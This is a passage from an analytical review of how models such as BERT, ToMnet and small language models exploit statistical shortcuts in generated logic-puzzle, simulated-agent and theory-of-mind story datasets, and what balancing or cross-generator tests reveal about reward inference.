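Adding a rule to a puzzle can make a new conclusion provable, but it can never make a provable one unprovable, a property logicians call monotonicity. With the same adjectives and facts, more rules therefore tend to mean more true answers, even without a bug in the sampler. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in Label-Priority puzzles and under even sampling, and they expect it in any dataset not deliberately constructed to avoid it.

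More facts also make statements easier to prove, so "true" becomes more likely. Rules with more conditions are harder to trigger, so a high average number of conditions makes "true" less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this average the branching factor and count each fact as a rule with one condition. A network can also combine these cues, and some combinations may be too complicated for a person to think of.

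The direction of such a cue comes from logic and will usually be the same in any reasonable set of puzzles, but its strength depends on the sampler, whose code determines how many rules, facts and conditions appear together. In the terms used for generated agents, only the strength is an artifact. A network that has learned how likely "true" is for 80 rules under one sampler will apply the wrong probability under another, even though having more rules favors "true" under both.

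### What it costs to remove a cue

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT depended on the number of rules by creating a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data. In this version, "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80, a range that covers 90% of the puzzles. They kept the dataset's size and its distribution of rule counts the same. The table gives the results at depth 6.

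| Training puzzles | Rule-Priority test | Balanced test | Label-Priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The network trained on the original puzzles lost 7.2 points on the balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that only its use of the rule count can explain this, which seems slightly too strong. The network trained on balanced puzzles also scored 2.6 points lower on them than on the originals, so the balanced puzzles may be somewhat harder. But that would explain less than half of the drop, and training on balanced puzzles also raised the score on Label-Priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% that a network reached when trained on Label-Priority puzzles. Other cues, or difficulty with unfamiliar puzzles, must account for the rest.

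Balancing discards puzzles until both answers are equally common. Of the 2,322 Rule-Priority puzzles with 80 rules, only 339 would have remained. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many puzzles as they needed, 5.6 million in total, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Extending the balance to 110 rules would have required over 100 times as many puzzles and 200 hours.

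The cost rises quickly because it depends on how rare the less common answer is. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the same answer, balancing them takes about 0.5 / (1 − p) times the data. Combining cues makes the answer more predictable and pushes p toward 1:

| Puzzles with these features | Share with the answer "true" | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
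| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are lower bounds because each covers only one combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many cues together is computationally infeasible.

That conclusion holds for their method, which discards whole puzzles, but another method could remove the three cues in the table while discarding fewer. All three cues depend only on the facts and rules, not on the question. If the program asked two questions about each set of facts and rules, one with the answer "true" and one with the answer "false", none of these cues could predict the answer. The program would have to drop only the sets in which everything or nothing is provable. Cues that involve the question, such as how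 many rules lead to the adjective it asks about, would remain.

Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) did something similar in *ROBUSTLR*, a benchmark with a modified Label-Priority sampler and three possible answers, true, false and unknown. They made the answers about equally common for each set of facts and rules, partly by discarding lopsided sets. The language models they trained on such data, RoBERTa and T5, were almost perfect on new puzzles from the same source, but small edits still led to inconsistent answers. For example, if Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, then "Erin is kind" is true. If the rule is edited to require Charlie to be tall and round, the answer should change to unknown. The models often got such changes wrong, especially when they involved negation. Larger versions of T5 did better but still worse than people. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the errors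 partly to leftover cues and partly to the difficulty of the task, so balancing the answers may have worked as intended without being enough.

### Replications and other models

*Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern. The network trained on Rule-Priority puzzles scored 50.0% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 6, and balancing the rule count raised this to 57.2%. In the other direction, accuracy again fell, to a low of 60.2% at depth 3, and then partly recovered. The odd recovery in the original experiment was therefore probably not an accident of one training run.

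BART, a language model of similar size that can write text, also depended on cues, despite being trained to write out a whole proof before giving the answer. After training on Rule-Priority puzzles, it scored 84.5% on puzzles of that kind and 75.2% on Label-Priority puzzles. Balanced training data raised the Label-Priority score to 83.2%. The version trained on Label-Priority puzzles also learned that deep puzzles more often have the answer "false", and it gave that answer too often as depth increased. A version that learned one proof step at a time, with a separate program keeping track of the proof, largely avoided these cues.

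Zhang and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to other language models with the same general design, and the results for BART, RoBERTa and T5 are consistent with this. But all of these models date from 2018 to 2020 and are far smaller than current ones. Today's models might still learn the cues when trained on such data, or they might already reason well enough not to need them. Experiments on the older models don't show which.

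### The counterpart in reward inference

This is an inference from the puzzle experiments, not a finding about reward inferrers. Rule-Priority resembles programs that lay out a world before choosing the goal, and Label-Priority resembles those that choose the goal first. One XLand procedure chooses the goal first, then adjusts the world so that everything the goal involves is present and accessible. In worlds that contain only some of the possible objects, an object's presence is then evidence that it belongs to the goal. Stooke and colleagues' evaluation worlds avoid this problem because each contains one object of every color and shape.

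The rule count also has a natural counterpart in the length of the agent's path. The shortest route through two objects is never shorter than the shortest route to either one, just as adding a rule never makes a conclusion unprovable. Long paths will therefore be evidence of composite goals under almost any generator with competent agents. The strength of this evidence depends on grid size, object placement and the grammar's weights. An inferrer could learn that paths of more than ten steps usually indicate a two-object goal, but this shortcut would fail in a world where single objects are often 15 steps away.

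Balancing the data would also be possible here, but would require a similar increase in dataset size. If 99% of three-step paths belong to agents that want a single object, making single objects and pairs equally common among those paths would take about 50 times the data. Running agents with different goals in the same world, as already suggested to prevent memorization, would require less data, much like asking two questions about the same rules. But path length would still be a cue to the goal.

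BERT's drop in accuracy from one sampler to the other shows that it hadn't learned to reason, because correct reasoning gives the same answers under both. But a reward inferrer that reasons perfectly can still lose accuracy when its prior doesn't match the new generator, as in the earlier example with near and far objects. To tell this mismatch from a failure to interpret behavior, one has to run the inferrer on the new generator's trajectories and compare its probabilities with the reference posterior for the generator it trained on.

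## What do simulated agents reveal besides their goals?

The programmer also writes the agents, and how they plan and make mistakes determines the likelihood, which is the probability of a path given a goal. A habit of the simulated agents can make a path reveal much more about the goal than the same path would if a person had taken it. Correcting the prior doesn't remove such habits, and the goal-swap test doesn't detect them because it holds the agent's moves fixed and the clue is in the moves.

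### Ties and mistakes

On a grid there are usually several equally short routes to an object, so a planner needs a rule for breaking ties between equally good moves. The simplest code takes the first one on its list. Suppose "up" comes first, and one object is three cells to the right of the agent, while another is three cells to the right and three cells up. An agent that wants the second object always goes up first, so a first step to the right proves that the agent wants the first object. If the planner broke ties at random, half of the agents that want the second object would also go right first. With equally common goals, the probability that an agent going right first wants the first object would then be 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

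A person who wants the second object may well start by going right, and an inferrer trained on the up-first planner would then infer the wrong object with certainty. Once the person turned upward, they would be on a path that the generator never produces for either object, and training does not determine what the inferrer outputs for such a path. Rabinowitz and colleagues avoided this by breaking ties at random.

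A similar problem arises when all agents make mistakes in the same way. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which an agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the total reward the agent can expect after that action, and β controls how reliably it picks the better one. If every simulated agent has the same β, the rate of mistakes indicates how much the agent cares about the choice. If a person with a β of 1 picks the better of two moves 73% of the time, the moves differ in Q by about 1. An inferrer trained on agents with a β of 3 would estimate the difference at 0.33, because it would attribute the person's mistakes to a weak preference instead of a low β.

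People also make systematic mistakes. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that designers of interactive systems commonly assume people are rational with some randomness, and that psychologists have documented systematic violations of rationality since the 1970s. They also describe a dataset of people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. A mixture of classic psychological theories matched an unconstrained neural network at predicting these choices, with less data. This suggests that a single error model is too simple even for a choice between two gambles.

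*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

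A bias can also make a goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent walks away from a hole whatever its reward, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so only the optimist's path reveals what the agent wants. A generator with the wrong planner can therefore mislead an inferrer about both which goal a path points to and how much the path reveals. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behavior can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

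### Random agents from another population

Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiment with agents that moved at random is the most direct test of an observer on agents from outside its training population. The observer was a theory-of-mind model and the agents had no goals, so the experiment is evidence about how an observer learns a population's habits, not about reward inference itself.

Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities for five actions (four directions and staying put) from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is 0.01, one agent almost always moves left and another almost always moves up. When α is 3, most agents mix their actions. For each value of α, they trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents. Each network received between zero and ten single actions from an agent's past episodes and predicted the agent's first action in a new gridworld.

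If an agent has taken some action n times out of N, the Bayesian probability that it will take the action next is

(α + n) / (5α + N).

With no observations, this is 0.2 for any α. After one observed action, the probability of a repeat is 1.01/1.05, or about 0.96, when α is 0.01, and 4/16, or 0.25, when α is 3. (These figures treat α as a value for each action, which is the usual convention. The paper calls it only a "concentration parameter", and if α were the total for all five actions, the figures would be 0.99 and 0.40.)

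The ToMnets kept applying the prior of their training population to agents from a different population. The formula shows how much this increases log loss. The table gives the expected log loss of an ideal observer after one observed action. Assigning probability 0.2 to every action would give a log loss of 1.61.

| Observer's training population | Tested on agents with α = 0.01 | Tested on agents with α = 3 |
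|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| α = 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

An observer that expects predictable agents does much worse on unpredictable ones than if it had ignored their behavior. It reasons soundly from a prior that is wrong for these agents, and a few more observations don't fully correct the error. After an agent has moved left twice and once in each other direction, this observer gives staying put a probability of 0.002, compared with 0.15 for the observer trained on agents with an α of 3.

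Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on both populations together, and it learned to adjust its predictions to the kind of agent it seemed to be observing. If the two kinds are equally common, the Bayesian probability that an agent will repeat its first action is the average of 0.96 and 0.25, or 0.61. If the second action differs from the first, the probability that the agent is unpredictable rises to 95%, and if it matches, the probability falls to 21%. Training on a mixture therefore lets an observer infer an agent's habits from its behavior, but only habits that the mixture contains. This observer would classify an agent that strictly alternated between left and right as unpredictable, however long it kept alternating.

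### Agents that are trained networks

A programmer can train networks to act instead of writing a planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained three species of these agents. The first was blind but had memory, and received only its last action and reward as input. The second saw a window of 5 by 5 cells but had no memory, and the third had both the window and memory. An agent earned the full reward by reaching a subgoal and then its preferred object, which was one of four. The ToMnet trained on 120 agents, ten for each combination of species and preferred object, each trained from a different random seed. Another 120 agents, from ten new seeds, served as the test set.

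The ToMnet's loss for predicting the next action was 0.72 on the training agents and 0.73 on the test agents, so it had not simply memorized individual networks. But the test agents had the same designs, learning algorithm and rewards as the training agents, so this comparison can't show whether the ToMnet relied on a habit that the algorithm gives all of its networks. It also doesn't show how the ToMnet would handle a fourth species or a person. Rabinowitz and colleagues narrowed the selection within the three species too, by training 33 networks for each condition and keeping the 20 that earned the most reward. This probably removed many agents that had failed to learn their goal, which makes the labels more accurate but leaves out incompetent agents.

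The ToMnet also detected a difference between agents that nobody had designed or known about. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited how much information the agent embedding could hold, the agents with sight but no memory fell into two clusters. By comparing the ToMnet's predictions for the two clusters, they found that these agents all explored by following walls, some by the left-hand rule and others by the right-hand rule. The reward doesn't favor either side, so the difference must come from chance events in training.

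Such a quirk can reveal the goal if the programmer trains a separate network for each reward. Suppose there are four goals, with one network per goal, and each network settles on a side by chance. An inferrer that knew only which side an agent follows would identify the goal 47% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. With ten networks per goal, the figure drops to 33%, because both sides then usually occur under every goal. But networks differ in many ways, and if an inferrer can recognize each network by its combination of quirks, it can identify the goal of any agent from the training set, even with ten networks per goal. This helps it little with new agents.

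Rabinowitz and colleagues' design prevents this, although they describe it only as a way to enlarge the population. They reused each trained network for all four goals by rearranging its input. For example, if a network had learned to seek blue objects, they gave it the positions of the pink objects in place of those of the blue ones, and it then sought pink ones. The same wall-following habit therefore appeared under every label, so the ToMnet couldn't use it to predict the preferred object. In the version with limited information, the embedding represented an agent's species and preferred object in separate dimensions.

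Rabinowitz and colleagues checked whether the ToMnet used the past episodes by giving it the embedding of a different agent. The action loss on test agents rose from 0.73 to 1.69, which is higher than the 1.12 loss of a network with no information about the agent's past or current behavior. The ToMnet therefore relied on the embedding, but the swap often changed the species and the goal together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

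### Learning the biases along with the rewards

If assuming the wrong planner leads to large errors, one alternative is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tested this in reward inference. Their network is a planner that takes a world and a reward and outputs a policy, not an inferrer in the sense used here. To infer a reward, they hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward until the planner's output matches the demonstrator's behavior.

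Their simulated demonstrators moved through grids of 14 by 14 cells, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased:

- The naive one overvalues rewards that are close and gives in to them along the way.
- The sophisticated one has the same weakness but plans a route that avoids temptation.
- The myopic one looks only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident one underestimates the risk of slipping into a neighboring cell.
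- The underconfident one overestimates that risk.

Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in total. Shah and colleagues compared two ways of learning the planner, each with 8,000 demonstrations. The first trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards of the other 1,000. The second uses no known rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. For comparison, they also trained the same kind of network only on optimal agents or only on Boltzmann agents, and used it to infer the rewards of all twelve demonstrators. The table's last column shows results for an exact planning algorithm that assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator. All figures are the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

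| Demonstrator | Trained on optimal agents | Trained on Boltzmann agents | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
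| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

The first two columns compare performance across agent populations. A network trained on optimal agents earned only 8.5% when the demonstrator was noisy, while one trained on noisy agents still earned 73.9% when the demonstrator was optimal. The results for random agents are asymmetric in the same direction. A programmer who doesn't know how error-prone the real agents will be should probably make the simulated ones too noisy rather than too reliable.

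Assuming that demonstrators were optimal worked well when they were biased but not noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because these agents usually still end up at the best cell, and knowing its location is enough for a high score. Small biases might matter more in a task where the score depends on the whole route.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network as the planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner earned 98.1% and the two learning methods earned 86.9% and 88.5%. (Their text gives 86.2% for the second method, but in their table that figure belongs to a variant.) Their table supports the conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, both learning methods beat the exact planner by a wide margin, though an exact planner with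 the right noise model might have done better than either. The loss may also matter less now, since Schwarzer and colleagues came close to the maximum score on this benchmark without learning a planner.

Both learning methods need assumptions to get around the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Both assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, since people may well have different biases in different tasks. The methods also need either some tasks with known rewards or a demonstrator who is close to optimal. The second method assumes a near-optimal demonstrator, so it starts from an optimal planner. Without that starting point, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

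The version that failed was still better at predicting behavior. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the starting point. The exact planner, which inferred the best rewards for this demonstrator, predicted only 25.7%. These accuracies are hard to interpret because some moves are equally good, but they suggest that an inferred reward shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts behavior, since a wrong planner and a wrong reward can compensate for each other and still produce accurate predictions.

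### New preferences, new planners and people

Recent tests on new agents mostly change the agents' preferences but not how they plan. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, some of which they may wrongly believe to be closed. A network trained on 15 agents inferred each agent's preferences, beliefs and destination. Given half of a path, it predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time for familiar agents and 36.1% for agents with newly sampled preferences.

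These scores suggest that the network lost no accuracy on the new agents, but those agents were easier to predict. A Bayesian model that knew roughly how the simulator chooses routes improved from 34.8% to 40.4%. The network went from 1.5 points ahead of that model to 4.3 points behind it, so it may have learned something specific to its 15 training agents. However, each test set had only 480 episodes, and chance could explain some of the difference. All the agents took nearly shortest paths, so the test can't show whether the network depends on that habit.

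Work on goal recognition does vary the planner. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) trains a network on plans from one planning program, LPG, and tests it on data that include plans from another, LAMA. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard datasets reflect the biases of the planners that produced them. They generate five different plans for each goal and count how many of the five a recognizer gets right. In one block-stacking example, a leading recognizer that saw half of each plan got only one of the five right.

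The conclusion that the recognizer has a planner bias rests on weak evidence. The recognizer checks which of each goal's necessary conditions the agent has already achieved. It doesn't learn from data, so it can't have picked up a planner's habits in training. Scores fall when the recognizer must be right on more of the five plans to get credit, but this would happen without any bias. A recognizer that is right 80% of the time, independently for each plan, gets all five right only 33% of the time. The five-plan design would be more informative for a trained inferrer, especially if its training data contained only one of the plans.

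The closest evidence on how simulated behavior differs from human behavior comes from robots that learn by imitation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that planners move more smoothly and directly than human operators, that reinforcement learning may find strategies no person would demonstrate, and that adapted human demonstrations carry over human habits. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), robots trained on scripted demonstrations succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for robots trained on the same number of human demonstrations from matching starting positions. The scripted motions often ran at the limits of the controller's range. A two-line change to the generator removed this signature by limiting speed and rotation to levels measured in people. The pretrained model could then predict the scripted data as easily as human data. This shows that a programmer can find and remove a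 specific quirk, but not that the quirk caused the gap in success.

A generator can also roughly match people's average performance without matching their mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) simulated people by adding random noise to optimal actions. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the simulated people averaged 26.6 points and real people averaged 30.3. Even so, synthetic data may never capture the kinds of mistakes that real users make, according to the paper. This matters for reward inference because an inferrer has to decide which parts of a person's behavior are mistakes and which reflect what the person wants.

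## What happens when language models are trained on generated stories about minds?

Some generators produce stories instead of trajectories. A program moves characters and objects, turns the events into sentences and adds questions about what a character believes. Because the program tracks who saw what, it can label every question with the right answer, and language models can train on thousands of them. The experiments below test theory of mind in language models, mostly with questions about where a character believes an object is. None of them infers a reward, so their results carry over to reward inference only by analogy.

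### The first repair

The stories are based on the Sally-Anne test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, examined ToM-bAbi, an earlier set of such generated stories. They answered every question with a few rules that don't identify any of the characters. If the question contains the word "beginning", the answer is the first location mentioned. If it contains "really", the answer is the last location mentioned. If the question is where someone will look, and anyone leaves after the story introduces the object, the answer is the last location mentioned before the final exit.

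These rules worked because the program had a separate template for each kind of story. If nobody left the room, for example, everyone's beliefs were true. Le and colleagues built a replacement, ToMi. One randomized program produces all of its stories, then discards some to balance the kinds of story. They also shuffled the order of events, added irrelevant characters and sentences, and varied whose beliefs the questions concern. Each story comes with six questions, and a model gets credit only if it answers all six correctly.

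The old rules still answered 77.5% of ToMi's questions but earned credit for only 36.5% of the stories. The best of three neural networks earned credit for 66.8%. On questions about a single character's false belief, that network scored 55%. The other two scored 13% and 10%, presumably because they named the object's true location.

### An audit of eight datasets

Seven years later, Zhong, Lai and colleagues encountered the same problem (*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, 2026). They trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of generated stories with questions of increasing difficulty, and it did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. They then checked eight theory-of-mind datasets in two ways.

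In the first check, Zhong and colleagues give a language model a small labeled sample that covers the dataset's question types and answers, and the model proposes rules such as "choose the last container mentioned". They turn each rule into a fixed program and run it on held-out questions. A rule counts as a shortcut if its accuracy is at least 0.2 above the baseline and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05). The baseline is either random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever is more accurate. They repeat the procedure three times.

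The second check tests whether features of an option's wording, such as its length or its overlap with the story, reveal whether it is correct. Zhong and colleagues compute each feature's mutual information with correctness, scaled from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). A dataset fails if the average over all features is 0.15 or more.

Four datasets passed: OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. The table shows the main rules for the four that failed.

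| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost agent (the first one named in the question) leaves | 95% overall, 99% on the hardest questions |
| ExploreToM | For questions about rooms, name the only or most prominent room; for questions about containers, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Answer that a person knows something if their name appears in the short version of the conversation; reject any option that contains "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
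| ToMi | Give the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 100% and 98% on those questions |

Of the four failures, those in Hi-ToM and ExploreToM are more serious because their rules answer the questions about beliefs. ToMi's two rules answer only the questions about where the object is now and where it was at first. Le and colleagues included these questions as controls, to check that a model had followed the story, and answering them doesn't require theory of mind. The cues in FANToM come from the wording of its questions and answers and have little to do with how its characters' beliefs arise.

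Zhong and colleagues point out that most of these datasets were meant for evaluation, so a shortcut in them is not necessarily a design mistake. A shortcut may do little harm in a test if the model has never learned it, but it matters much more in training, which rewards the model for finding it.

### What a passing result means

Zhong and colleagues describe the four datasets that passed their audit as "shortcut-free", but passing means only that the audit found no shortcut. Both thresholds can miss shortcuts. A rule that is always right on a fifth of the questions, where guessing would be right half the time, raises overall accuracy by only 10 percentage points, so the dataset still passes. Averaging the wording scores can also hide a strong cue. If one feature scores 0.6 and four others score zero, the average is 0.12. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may have missed some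 shortcuts.

One of their own experiments suggests it may have. They had a language model change a key word in OpenToM and ToMATO stories, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. A model trained only on the correct answers dropped from 83.1% to 66.0% on OpenToM and from 87.9% to 73.8% on ToMATO. A model trained to reason before answering lost 7.9 and 4.7 points. Some of these losses come from rewrites that made the right answer ambiguous, which Zhong and colleagues blame for most of the reasoning model's remaining errors. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the other model lost two to three times as much on the same stories.

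*Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies that test theory of mind in language models. Almost all checked the data for problems that people would notice, but fewer than half checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. Every study in which a model outperformed people skipped the second kind of check.

That is only a correlation, so Soubki and Rambow also trained three small language models, with 110 to 248 million parameters, on four of the datasets. The models scored between 93% and 100% on SimpleToM and BigToM, the two datasets whose designers had reported better-than-human performance or seemed likely to find it. On the other two, they scored between 49% and 66%. A high score from such a small model suggests that a dataset is easy or contains surface cues, but doesn't show which.

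FANToM was among the datasets on which the small models did poorly, although it failed Zhong and colleagues' audit. The two teams probably looked at different types of question. The conflicting results show that neither method can replace the other, since a team that relied only on the small models would have considered FANToM sound.

### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

The Hi-ToM benchmark, which He, Wu and colleagues introduced in *HI-TOM* (2023), tests reasoning about beliefs within beliefs. Five agents enter a room that contains an object in a container. In turn, each may move the object to another container before leaving. A story has one to three such rounds, and half the stories also include misleading messages between agents. A first-order question is about where one agent thinks the object is. A fourth-order question might be "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily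 thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Each question has 15 options, so random guessing is right 6.7% of the time. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026).

Hi-ToM avoids an obvious cue in earlier datasets, where the right answer was always one of the last two containers in the story. In Hi-ToM, each quarter of the story contains between 19% and 29% of the right answers. But these figures combine all questions, which can hide a strong imbalance among questions of the same order.

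For example, in a one-round story without messages, Chloe leaves, and then Oliver moves the tangerine and leaves. Oliver knows that Chloe missed the move, so he thinks that she thinks the tangerine is where it was when she left. If Oliver had left first, he wouldn't know about any later move, so he would think that she thinks it is where it was when he left. The same argument works for longer chains of beliefs, so in such stories the right answer is always the object's location when the first of the agents named in the question leaves.

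A fourth-order question names four of the five agents. These include the first agent to leave the room four times out of five, so a model can usually answer with the object's location when the first agent left, without reading the names. A first-order question names only one agent, who is the first to leave a fifth of the time.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on Hi-ToM, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table compares their results with the first-exit rule. The rule's scores are calculated for one-round stories without messages, assuming that each agent moves the object half the time, always to a new container.

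| Order of the question | First-exit rule | Before training | Trained on fourth order only | Trained on first to third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39% | 65.8% | 35.0% | 73.3% |
| Second | 61% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Third | 78% | 29.2% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 90% | 34.2% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

Before training, the model mostly did worse as the questions became more complex. After training on the first three orders, its accuracy rose with each order and was highest on the fourth, which it hadn't been trained on. Sarangi and Salam attribute this to artifacts in the story templates but don't identify one. The first-exit rule is a plausible candidate, since the model trained only on fourth-order questions scored within nine points of that rule at every order. The match is only suggestive, because the real stories are often longer and contain messages. The model trained on three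 orders must also have used the names to some extent, since it got 73.3% of first-order questions right.

Zhong and colleagues report a slightly different rule, and it is hard to see how it reaches 99% as worded. In the example where Chloe leaves before Oliver moves the tangerine, the rule wrongly gives the new location. It also doesn't specify which exit counts when an agent leaves several times. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints a full three-round story in which the tangerine is in the right place on Oliver's first two exits but not on his third. The program that Zhong and colleagues tested may therefore differ from their description of it.

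Whether using the first exit by a named agent is a shortcut is also debatable. In a one-round story without messages, this rule provably gives the right answer about nested beliefs, and a person might well work it out. It fails once someone can watch in secret, because the agents then no longer know what the others have seen. Ignoring the names and always using the first exit in the story is clearly a shortcut.

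Lu and colleagues found that very small models can learn whatever is needed to score well on Hi-ToM. They trained models on questions up to the third order, along with some ExploreToM stories, and tested them on fourth-order questions. A model with half a billion parameters improved from 23.8% to 85.8% with reinforcement learning, and to 88.2% when trained directly to give the correct answers. A somewhat larger model gave responses that were 88% shorter after training, while its score on the original benchmark rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, so it was evidently not writing out anyone's beliefs step by step.

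Their best reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, behaved differently. When they removed the conclusion from its written reasoning and gave the rest to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, that model's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. The reasoning must have contained useful information about the answer, although it may sometimes have revealed the answer before the conclusion. A high score on a dataset with a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the shortcut.

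### Training on one generator and testing on another

ExploreToM differs from the other three failing datasets because its designers also intended it for training. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose characters, places and objects. They then search for sequences of events about which a chosen language model answers questions badly. A program tracks each character's beliefs and supplies the correct answers. The stories can include secret observers and distracted witnesses, which Hi-ToM lacks. On one set of stories, GPT-4o got only 9% of the questions right.

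This search makes the stories difficult for a model that hasn't trained on them, but it doesn't remove regularities that a model could learn in training. For example, the ExploreToM room rule in the table above covers 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of those, and the container rule is right on 72% of the rest. Lu and colleagues also found that 22% of all questions have the answer "yes" and only 4% have the answer "no", so always answering "yes" is right on about 85% of the yes/no questions. They dropped these questions from their training data because the imbalance interfered with learning.

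Zhong and colleagues used ExploreToM to measure what training on a dataset with shortcuts does. They trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in three ways. In supervised training, the model learns to output the correct answer. In reinforcement learning with reasoning, it writes out its reasoning first and earns a reward for a correct answer in the right format. The third method also rewards correct answers, but the model doesn't write out its reasoning. They then ran a cross-generator test by evaluating the models on Hi-ToM, which comes from a different generator that poses the same inference problem.

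The table gives the results for the larger model. The last two columns are for models trained and tested on two datasets that passed the audit.

| Training method | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM, after training on ExploreToM | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| Supervised | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
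| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% | 87.1% |

All three methods raised ExploreToM scores by more than 30 points and lowered Hi-ToM scores by 8 to 10. Sarangi and Salam found much the same with their own training setup. Their model reached 85.1% on ExploreToM, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 44.4% to 37.1%. The largest drop was on fourth-order questions, from 34.2% to 22.5%. That drop would make sense if the model had learned to name the last container, since the right answers to fourth-order questions tend to come early in a round.

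The ranking of the methods also changed. At both model sizes for which Zhong and colleagues report a comparison, reinforcement learning with reasoning did best on the two datasets that passed the audit and worst on ExploreToM. For the larger model, the version without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, so someone who compared the methods only on ExploreToM would have chosen the one that does worst on cleaner data. This second result is less reliable. Less than two points separate the three methods on ExploreToM, and supervised training came first there for the smaller model, so the exact order means little.

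Training on ExploreToM also made the written reasoning worse. Another language model rated its logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 afterwards. Its rating for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, probably because a model that writes almost nothing has few chances to contradict the story. But after training on OpenToM, logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3.

The drop on Hi-ToM is harder to interpret because Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own. A model could lose points there because its theory of mind got worse, or because it learned a rule from ExploreToM that conflicts with Hi-ToM's shortcut. The experiment shows that training on ExploreToM did not help the models on Hi-ToM, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

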